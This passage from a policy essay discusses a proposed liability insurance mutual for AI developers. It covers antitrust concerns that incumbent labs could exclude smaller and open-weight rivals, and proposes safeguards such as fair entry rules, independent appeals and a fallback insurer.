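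A general antitrust waiver looks unlikely. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned of "moat digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) says a narrower bill, which Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July, would protect developers that share information about threats. It would let one developer warn the others about a faulty test environment, but it would not clearly cover a joint decision to refuse someone insurance.

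### Keeping smaller developers out

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, argues that the leading labs could preserve their lead by calling for stricter safety and then writing everyone else's rules. His company competes with theirs, but the concern is reasonable. People in the industry raised the same concern about the planned standards body, particularly its effect on open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run them. The three founders would write the criteria for which models need evaluation, and those criteria could eventually apply to companies that did not help draft them.

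A mutual could exclude rivals more effectively than a standards body. If Trout's mandate made the mutual the only seller of compulsory insurance, its members would control whether a new competitor could enter the market.

The pool's members could keep out a smaller competitor without rejecting its application, by setting requirements that it could not meet. For example, an inspection programme that cost each developer $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 percent at one with sales of $100 million. A credit rule like Nuclear Electric's, or a minimum size like Oil Insurance's, would have the same effect. Both rules also have the legitimate purpose of making sure that members can pay their assessments.

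Open-weight models pose a harder problem. Once the parameters are public, the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model, watch how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. An insurer could honestly conclude that this makes the liability larger and longer-lasting. Members that sell access to closed models would also profit from that conclusion, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was based on the risk or on those members' commercial interests.

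Governments could reduce the danger by applying the mandate only to models with specified dangerous capabilities, so that most small developers would never need the mutual. They could also approve the mutual only if its entry rules were fair. It would have to publish its requirements, apply them to existing members first, and charge a small developer for the risk it added instead of a flat fee. A higher price for open-weight models, based on evidence open to challenge, would be easier to justify than a ban.

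Members should probably not vote on applications. Oil Insurance leaves admission to its management, and Nuclear Electric's contract does not provide for a vote. A rejected developer could appeal to a panel without ties to the members, and the mutual could be required to report every refusal, and the reasons for it, to a regulator.

A fallback insurer would also help. US states make sure that drivers whom no car insurer wants can still buy basic cover, often by assigning them to insurers in turn. A joint underwriting association could do the same for developers that the mutual turns away. But a fallback that accepted everyone would take away the mutual's most powerful sanction, because a reckless developer could simply insure there instead. The fallback would therefore need its own safety requirements, and inspectors who could tell whether the mutual had rejected a company because it was dangerous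 or because it competed with the mutual's members.
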